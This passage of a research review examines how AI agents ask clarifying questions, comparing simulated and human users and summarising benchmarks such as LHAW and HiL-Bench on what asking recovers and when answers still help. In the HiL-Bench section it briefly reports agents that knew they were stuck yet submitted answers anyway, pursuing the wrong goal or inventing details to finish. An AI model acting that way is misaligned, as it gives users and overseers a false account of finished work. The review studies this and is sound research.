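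People rejected a wrong plan without giving the fact that would correct it in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Their replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters without spaces and punctuation, compared with the simulated user's 35. But people didn't give less information overall. They disclosed 1.36 notes per reply, and the simulated user disclosed 1.24.

The calibrated operator used in the main tests imitates these habits. On each turn, a program decides whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, at rates taken from the human sessions. A language model then picks the notes that the question is about, and a second call to the model writes a reply of suitable length. This operator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Across 11 measures of how it replied, its average distance from people was 0.213, against 0.395 for the ordinary simulated user.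 That comparison slightly favors the calibrated operator, because it includes participants whose sessions set the rates and because this version was the closest match among several.

The calibrated operator, which was more realistic than the ordinary one, changed the scores only slightly. In a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks, the first plan was unworkable on 16 tasks with the calibrated operator and 14 with the ordinary one, compared with one or two when the operator's first message contained every fact. The final plan was optimal on 20 tasks with the calibrated operator and 17 with the ordinary one, even though the calibrated operator was less forthcoming after mistakes. Each task was run only once, so the small differences between the two operators could easily be chance.

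### Where simulated users differ from people

Other comparisons have found larger effects. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. A simulated user might open with a name, an email address and an order number, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated users often politely tried another approach.

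*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on mathematics problems or documents. In the mathematics sessions, people averaged 15.5 words per message, while a simulated user with basic instructions averaged almost 90. Similarly, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that people usually worked through travel, recipe and learning plans step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start.

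The timing of a simulated user's requests matters for research on clarifying questions because an agent never has to ask for a fact the user volunteers. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions with new agents and several kinds of simulated user. One kind had a list of what the real user had wanted but no guidance about when to mention it. It requested something earlier than the real user had in 77.5% of its replays, compared with 33.1% for a version that tracked what had prompted each request.

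Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success with real people as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a retail agent with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

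Part of that mismatch probably comes from how the tasks were selected. When the agent fails a task five times out of five, the cause is bad luck as well as difficulty, so it would probably do better in a new set of runs even with the same simulated user. The agent's average success rates across the six levels were much closer, at 50% with the simulated user (by design) and 45.2% with Americans.

Within that average, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the model that simulated the user could raise the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A gain of a few percentage points from a new way of asking questions could therefore be smaller than the effect of using a different model to simulate the user.

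The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people came from the participants, who misunderstood a task or completed only part of it. An agent might prevent some of these errors by confirming what it has been told, but a test with a simulated user who rarely makes them would show little of that benefit.

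Simulated users may also catch errors that real users would miss. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real replies to chatbots with simulated ones at the same point in the conversation. When the chatbot agreed with a claim that a judge model rated as wrong, real users objected 12.2% of the time, while a simulated user running on GPT-6 Luna objected 58.1% of the time. The simulated user sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated dispatcher with this habit would be too reliable, since real dispatchers can be wrong about their own drivers. Other models behaved differently, so Huang recommends checking each simulator separately.

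Using a larger model doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing, using a measure that is zero when two groups behave in the same ways equally often. Two groups of real users scored 0.03 on coding, while the best simulators scored about 0.25. In some model families, larger models behaved more like real users, but in others they did not.

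Some evidence also favors simulated users. Dou and colleagues gave each of theirs a profile of a real person's habits, such as message length and willingness to ask for explanations. In mathematics, this raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77. However, the profiles came from the human conversations that the simulated users were imitating, so someone had to collect those conversations first.

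A simulated user can pass for a person and still be a poor test of an agent. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions and had to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulated user follows a script based on the real user's messages, and Kim and colleagues found that it often had nothing suitable to say when a new agent took a different path. In 96.1% of its replays, it simply accepted the agent's work or told it to continue at least once.

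Improvements made with simulated users can carry over to people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used simulated users to train a model to ask about missing details of an image. They then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained model helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, and it asked fewer questions.

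### What this does to measured gains from asking

These differences can bias an experiment in either direction. A simulated user who answers every question clearly and correctly makes asking look more useful than it would be with people. A user who volunteers facts, or explains exactly what is wrong with a bad plan, makes it look safer not to ask.

The direction of the bias from simulated users depends on the comparison. In the coding study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents in the run without questions had no user to talk to, so an overly helpful simulated user could help only the agents that asked. The gain from asking would probably be somewhat smaller with real users. In customer-service tests, the simulated user keeps talking whether or not the agent asks anything, so both biases are present and may partly cancel out.

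Tang and colleagues' sessions with people in Ask2Decide give a rough idea of the error from using a simulated user instead. Missing facts raised the share of unworkable first plans by about 27 percentage points with people and about 45 points with the ordinary simulated user. After revisions, the effect was about 4 points with people and 6 with the simulated user. These results cover one agent on 22 tasks. There was also no run in which the agent couldn't ask questions, so the figures don't show how much people's answers improved the plans.

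Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents cheaply, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. Researchers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with both. Studies of clarifying questions would also benefit from repeating the run without questions with people, since a simulated user can distort that result too.

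## How much asking recovers on long tasks

In two studies, Scale AI, which builds datasets and tests for AI developers, ran agents with and without the ability to ask. Ask2Decide lacks this comparison. In LHAW, published in February 2026, asking recovered a little over half of the success lost to missing information on one set of tasks and much less on two others. In HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, most agents solved only a small share of the tasks they could solve with full information. In both studies a language model answers the agents' questions, so the doubts about the realism of simulated users apply here too.

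### How LHAW removes facts

Pu and colleagues started from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can choose and use the right tools across many connected services, SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real software, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm. A language model marks each piece of information in a prompt that could be removed and assigns it to one of four types:

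- Goal: what to produce, as when a user writes "Write the summary" without saying which one.
- Constraint: a rule or threshold, such as whether "top customers" means the biggest spenders or the most frequent buyers.
- Input: where to find something, such as the location of "the latest dataset".
- Context: background knowledge, such as which team "the team" refers to.

The model also rates how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file scores 1, because the task fails without it and the agent can't find it by searching. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

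These ratings are only a first filter, because agents can sometimes guess the missing information. One payroll task asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings and save them in a spreadsheet. The incomplete version drops the instruction to calculate anything but keeps the column headings "Name" and "Total Earnings", from which many agents could guess the rest. Pu and colleagues therefore use trial runs to sort the versions into outcome-critical (every run fails), benign (every run succeeds in the same way), and divergent (some runs succeed but the results vary). They discard versions that have become a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

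The final set has 285 versions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. In all of them, the missing details are deleted rather than replaced with vague wording. Vague wording was harder in a trial on TheAgentCompany, where Gemini 3 Flash's pass@3 was 19.2% when a vague phrase replaced the detail and 29.6% when the detail was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may leave a gap it notices. If real users tend to be vague, the released tasks may be somewhat easier than real requests.

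### What asking recovered

The table shows pass@3 on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Full prompt | Facts removed | Facts removed, can ask | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
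| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

Three models score 100% on the full prompt because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three had solved. The agents that could ask were also told that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. The gains therefore reflect both the chance to ask and strong encouragement to do so.

Asking recovered a little over half of the pass@3 lost to missing facts on MCP-Atlas, about a third on SWE-Bench Pro and about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. Averaged over the models, pass@3 on MCP-Atlas fell from 96% to 44% when facts were missing and rose to 73% when agents could ask. It fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro, and fell from 66% to 30% and rose to 37% on TheAgentCompany.

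Most of the gain on MCP-Atlas came from the outcome-critical tasks, where Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On the 20 benign tasks, the ability to ask made little difference, and GPT-5.2 solved two fewer with it. Four of the five models also ended up scoring higher when two details were missing than when one was. Pu and colleagues point out that the user has more to tell the agent in those cases. Two missing details may also be easier to notice than one.

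On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% with or without the ability to ask, but it asked in only 11% of its runs, so this result is weak evidence of how much answers help. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% without the ability to ask to 91% with it, slightly above the 88% it scored with the full prompts.

That gain is probably overstated. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical software tasks and all of the others, as we would expect if its own runs had been used to sort them. Some of those failures would then have been due to chance, as with the retail tasks that Seshadri and colleagues selected. The other three models tested on SWE-Bench Pro solved 26 to 45% of the outcome-critical tasks without asking.

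Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, so the differences between its runs with and without the option to ask give a rough idea of the noise. With the option, its checkpoint score, which gives partial credit for the parts of a task that work, was 7 points higher, and its pass@3 was one point lower.

Asking often isn't enough on TheAgentCompany, where Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its runs but gained only 5.9 points. On the outcome-critical tasks, the five models solved 45 to 63% with the full prompt but only 15 to 20% when they had to ask for the missing information. Telling GPT-5.2 to plan explicitly before acting made it ask more often, but its final score on these tasks barely changed, from 17.5% to 18.4%. All 85 task versions come from 13 original tasks, so these results may not hold for office work in general.

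Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions. It flagged too little clarification in 26% of the runs that included a question, and in 48% of the runs in that group that failed. The most common fault was combining several questions in one message. That criticism is debatable when each message interrupts someone, because combining questions means fewer interruptions.

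### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the gain in score by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 percentage points and asked 186 questions over 300 runs, which gives 0.17 points per question, or about six questions per point. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked about 15 questions per point.

This measure divides a percentage by a total count, so doubling the number of tasks would roughly halve it even if the agent behaved the same way. It is therefore only useful for comparing models on the same set of tasks. It can also favor agents that seldom ask. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points, or about four tasks.

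The gain from the next few questions is a more useful figure for deciding whether to ask. Pu and colleagues ran a test that gives a rough estimate of it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the MCP-Atlas tasks with different notes about the user. One note described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and included an instruction not to guess. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. A third described a user who was working on other things but available. The table shows the checkpoint scores; the score was 39.3% when the agent couldn't ask.

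| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% |
| Available but working | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |

In the executive setting, the agent asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points, or 0.13 per question. With no note, it asked 62 more questions and gained another 6.6 points, or 0.11 per extra question. In the supervisor setting, it asked a further 80 questions and gained another 2.3 points, or 0.03 per extra question. If avoiding an interruption were worth 0.05 points, the agent would ask too little in the executive setting and too much in the supervisor setting. The average gain per question doesn't show this, because it is 0.13 both with the executive note and with no note.

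The agent was somewhat selective about asking, averaging 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive. But the differences among the top scores are small enough to be noise. The notes also changed only what the agent believed about its user, and nobody was actually interrupted.

### HiL-Bench: several gaps, all of them necessary

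*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks in which the agent turns a plain-English question into a query. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of these, a fact is missing, as when a question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. In another 36%, the wording is ambiguous, as when a question refers to the Middle East, which can include different sets of countries. The other 22% are contradictions, as when a request for schools in northern California names schools in the south.

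The gaps must be realistic, independent of one another and practically impossible to guess. Trinh and colleagues reject a gap if the answer is a common default, such as three retries, because an experienced programmer might assume it. Reference models must not pass a finished task more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when it has all the answers.

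The agent can ask a simulated expert questions. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Each question gets at most one answer, and very broad questions get none. In a check against human judgments, the model recognized 91% of the relevant questions, so an agent sometimes gets the reply "irrelevant question" even when its question is relevant.

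### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four resolve a different gap each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

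The measure can still give the same score to very different agents. With five gaps, an agent that asks two questions and resolves two gaps scores 57%, and so does one that asks nine questions and resolves four. Which agent is better depends on how much the missing facts matter and how much the user minds being asked, but Ask-F1 measures neither. A question about an unimportant parcel would count the same as one about the driver's 10:00 limit, though this is less of a problem in HiL-Bench, which requires every gap to be critical.

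### How the agents did

The table gives the April 2026 results, with task success as pass@3.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
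| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

Each database task had about four gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but only about a third of Gemini's questions addressed a gap. Trinh and colleagues suggest that asking about gaps is harder in software tasks because models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

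*HiL-Bench*, the April 2026 benchmark announcement by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, reports that in 45% of its "alignment failures", Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. These failures involve pursuing the wrong goal or inventing something to complete the task. The 45% is 9 of 20 database runs in which Claude had no way to ask for help. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20. That still suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills, but the evidence is weak.

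### Why the two studies differ so much

LHAW and HiL-Bench both use software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 solved 91% of LHAW's versions when it could ask, while the later GPT-5.4 solved 1.3% of HiL-Bench's. The difference is mainly due to how the researchers selected the tasks. LHAW includes many tasks that agents can solve without the missing detail, and GPT-5.2 solved 69% of its software tasks without asking. HiL-Bench keeps only tasks that agents almost never pass without asking, and an agent normally needs every answer to succeed.

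As in Ask2Decide, one missed fact can spoil the whole task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four in 14% of single attempts and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on the database tasks. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, but it scored 17.3%, so it probably resolved all the gaps in some tasks and very few in others.

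Task selection doesn't fully explain the difference. On LHAW's outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, where agents rarely succeeded without asking, Opus 4.5 still reached 70% when it could ask. LHAW also removes only one or two details, and its simulated user can answer several questions in one message. In HiL-Bench, an agent needs a separate, well-aimed question for each of three to five gaps.

Many HiL-Bench gaps also appear only after the agent starts work. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it inspect the database, run queries or look up business rules. It could still ask questions, but the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were the least affected, since they often appear in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these gaps. Exploring first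 delays the questions, and a separate experiment on LHAW tasks measures how that delay affects the value of an answer.

Neither study shows how much asking would recover in ordinary work, because the researchers set how often critical gaps appeared. Pu and colleagues chose the mix of critical and benign gaps, and Trinh and colleagues put several critical gaps in every task. In ordinary work, a dispatcher's requests might contain one critical gap a week or five a day.

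### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a numerical reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks, where the success rate rose from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose by 17 points and the success rate from 1% to 7%. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, though by less. The results are promising, but each test used only 30 tasks, so the six-point rise in success on software tasks is about two tasks.

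The reward sets a low threshold for asking a question. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end. Under this reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. A busy dispatcher might set a much higher threshold. Every training task also had gaps, so the model had no complete requests from which to learn when not to ask.

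### Other coding tools and newer models

In the original HiL-Bench tests, all agents ran in SWE-agent, a research program that connects a model to its tools. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the tests with commercial coding tools. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%. Much stronger instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask, raised Codex's score to 53% and increased its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions found for Claude Code raised its score only to 15%. A low score on HiL-Bench can therefore come from the tool and its instructions as well as from the model.

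Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. Several of these models now solve most tasks that agents almost never pass without asking, so the April results no longer describe the best agents.

It is hard to say exactly how fast this happened. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard, but Trinh and colleagues reported 24% for it across both kinds of task, and Scale Labs does not explain the difference. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3%, below Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although the margins of error overlap. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them.

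Even the best HiL-Bench score leaves some room for improvement. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed three agents with scores above 99% on a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that missing facts cause many of the remaining failures on HiL-Bench. The HiL-Bench ranking lists only the share of tasks solved, so it doesn't show whether the top model asked a few good questions per task or many.

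## How late in a task an answer still helps

Trinh and colleagues found that many gaps appear only during the work, so an agent can't always ask everything at the beginning. But work done before the answer arrives may rest on a wrong guess. If the dispatcher mentions the 10:00 limit while the agent is still drafting routes, the agent only has to change the draft, but once the van has left, it may be too late to fix the route.

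### Commitment

Gulati and colleagues describe this with a quantity they call commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. They propose that

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

where *C*(*t*) is the commitment at time *t*.

When the chance of a limit was 20%, the answer was worth 1.4 to the delivery agent at the start. Suppose the agent has since taken ten actions. Four only looked things up, and six depended on the long route, such as telling customers when to expect the van. Commitment is then 0.6, and the answer is worth at most 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the penalty for interrupting is 0.5, the question may still be worth asking. After two more actions that depend on the long route, the answer is worth at most 0.47, and the agent should no longer ask.

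Gulati and colleagues assume this bound rather than prove it. It treats every dependent action as permanent, although an agent can redraft a route in seconds. Harmless work can also raise the bound without repairing anything. If the delivery agent read ten more files after its first ten actions, for example, commitment would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The bound is more useful as a rough prediction that a fact that shapes every step should lose its value sooner than one that only a few steps need.

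### Supplying the answer at a fixed moment

To test how late an answer still helps, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had made by deleting details, and ran agents on them more than 6,000 times. Four models attempted the MCP-Atlas tasks and three attempted the rest. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, they received the missing detail in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the model usually took with full information. This measures how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

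The table shows pass@3. A pair is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing fact | Pairs | No answer | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Input | 28 | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
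| Context | 5 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Constraint | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Input | 50 | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint | 31 | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
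| Input | 24 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Context | 12 | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% |

Goals on MCP-Atlas fit the prediction best. An answer 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as full information, but by 70% it didn't help at all. In one task, the user wanted data exported as CSV, a spreadsheet format, but the models defaulted to JSON, a format for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished the export in the wrong format.

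On MCP-Atlas, answers that supplied missing inputs lost their value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. An agent can sometimes find a missing input itself, for example by listing the database tables and checking which one holds the customer records. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a missing constraint still helped 90% of the way through the task, with a score of 68% compared with 56% for no answer. TheAgentCompany shows little about timing, because the agents failed most of its tasks even with full information.

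### Is a late answer worse than none?

According to the paper's abstract, an answer of any type given past the midpoint of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The table doesn't support this. Of the 22 results for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through, 12 are above the score with no answer, four equal it and six are below it, three of them by a single point. All eight of these late results on SWE-Bench Pro are above it, by 12 to 35 points.

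A late answer can do harm. One task asked for a budget report but didn't say that the figures should be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale their finished figures and sometimes introduced rounding errors, which left them with less partial credit than agents that never found out. But the averages show almost no sign that this is typical.

The late gains on SWE-Bench Pro are also uncertain. A model normally took only one action on some of the tasks, so on those tasks all five messages arrived at action 1, and the "90%" results include some early answers. The scores are also noisy. On the context tasks, agents did worse with full information than with no answer.

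Most cells contain few pairs. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the number of successful pairs drops from 14 at 10% to nine at 30%, and several of those pairs are the same task run with different models. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% messages arrive at the same moment. The "no answer" column can include up to four pairs that the timed columns leave out, enough to produce a one-point gap.

The paper reports more task-model pairs than are possible. Thirty tasks and three models make at most 90 pairs on TheAgentCompany, but the paper lists 130. For SWE-Bench Pro, it lists 88, and the maximum is 54. The paper probably counted tasks that lacked two facts under both types.

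Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing pattern comes from the tasks rather than the models, because different models' scores rise and fall together. The correlations are 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 across all three benchmarks. But the correlation would also be high if the same tasks were easy for different models, regardless of timing.

Significance tests showed a clear benefit only when the answer concerned a goal or constraint, the missing fact was critical to the task, and the answer came no later than 30% of the way through. So there is reasonable evidence that a critical fact helps more early in a task, but very little evidence about exactly when it stops being useful.

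### Work thrown away

A late answer can also lead to wasted work, even when it doesn't change whether the agent succeeds. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the answer and it did not appear in the same task's full-information run. On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the actions before the answer were wasted when it came 10% of the way through the task, and 53% when it came 90% of the way through. In a task of 20 actions, that would be less than one wasted action with the early answer and between nine and ten with the late one. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share rose from zero to 22%, and on SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

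These figures are upper limits, since an action such as listing the database tables can be useful without appearing in the full-information run. The count also gives a discarded draft the same weight as an email the agent has to retract.

### Late information that did more good

A second timing experiment, in *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), found no general decline in success when information came later. Agents were given 165 tasks on shopping, mapping and other websites, and received an essential update 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13.9% of the tasks without the update, 47.3% when it came at 20% and 57.0% when it came at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47.3% with the update at 20% to 42.4% at 80%, still far above its 13.3% with no update.

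Opus may have done well with late updates because it had already found the right pages and needed to change only one entry. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late updates. This conclusion is doubtful, because their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 at 40, 60 and 80% are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3.1 on every website.

Giving an agent information in stages can even help when each new piece builds on the work already done. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 61 software tasks in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got every requirement at the start and 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and all 12 did better with stages.

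The staged agents got a new turn after each request, so the gain may come from the extra turns rather than from when the information arrived. The later requests also extended the software, whereas a late fact about the driver's hours would invalidate the route. Even so, when Feng and colleagues included error reports as well as new requests, 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check.

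### What the agent can undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that what limits a late change is whether the agent can reverse what it has done. They sort actions into four classes:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.
- Actions the agent can exactly undo, such as creating a file.
- Actions it can only make up for, such as sending an email and then a correction, or canceling a booking for a fee.
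- Permanent actions, such as a settled payment.

The tests used simulated jobs, such as planning an event. The user changed the request partway through, usually just after the agent had done something it couldn't fully undo, and a judge model rated the result from 1 to 5. The user was changing their mind rather than answering a question, but the agent has to repair its work in much the same way.

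Learning about the change midway lowered DeepSeek-V3's score much more when it couldn't simply reverse its actions. When every available tool was in the first two classes, the model scored 3.89 if it knew about the change from the start and 3.70 if it learned midway and undid the conflicting work. When half the tools were in the last two classes, the scores were 3.52 and 2.84.

How much work an agent discards depends on how it makes corrections. Across all the DeepSeek runs, undoing only the actions from the first conflict onward scored 3.07 and discarded 0.8 actions on average, while starting again scored 3.17 and discarded 11.4. *REVISE* (2026) describes a similar system that traces which steps used the outdated information and redoes only those, or more if its records are incomplete.

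A weaker agent may fail to repair its work. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.74 when it knew about the change from the start, 2.07 when it learned late and undid the conflicting work, and 2.08 when it ignored the change.

### When agents chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the agents could ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked its first at 50%.

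The paper calls this severely late for missing goals. That would be true on MCP-Atlas, but the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where supplying a missing goal earlier or later made no clear difference. The paper also labels GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". It asked in about half of the sessions, which is not obviously too often, since every task lacked something and the prompt said that critical information might be missing.

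Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though Claude asked less often and slightly later. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to show whose questions were better. All three models are fairly old, and the sessions covered only seven underlying tasks.

### At the start, at checkpoints or before an irreversible step

An agent that asks at the start hasn't committed to an approach, but it may not yet know what to ask. People have the same difficulty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied client conversations for 100 freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. In the first quarter of the conversation, clients disclosed an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from their opening request. They disclosed the rest later, but the timestamps don't show how much of the software had been built by then.

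An agent can often explore and still ask early, because much exploration is only reading. The delivery agent can open the calendars, check the orders and draft both routes without committing the dispatcher to anything. Asking at once makes sense when the goal is unclear, because a wrong goal can spoil everything that follows. Questions about inputs can usually wait until the agent has looked for the answer.

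After that, the natural time to ask is just before the agent's work starts to affect other people. For the delivery agent, that is before it sends customers their delivery times, which may be only a third of the way through the job. A fixed rule such as "ask within the first 10%" would miss this moment, because jobs of the same length can become hard to reverse at very different points.

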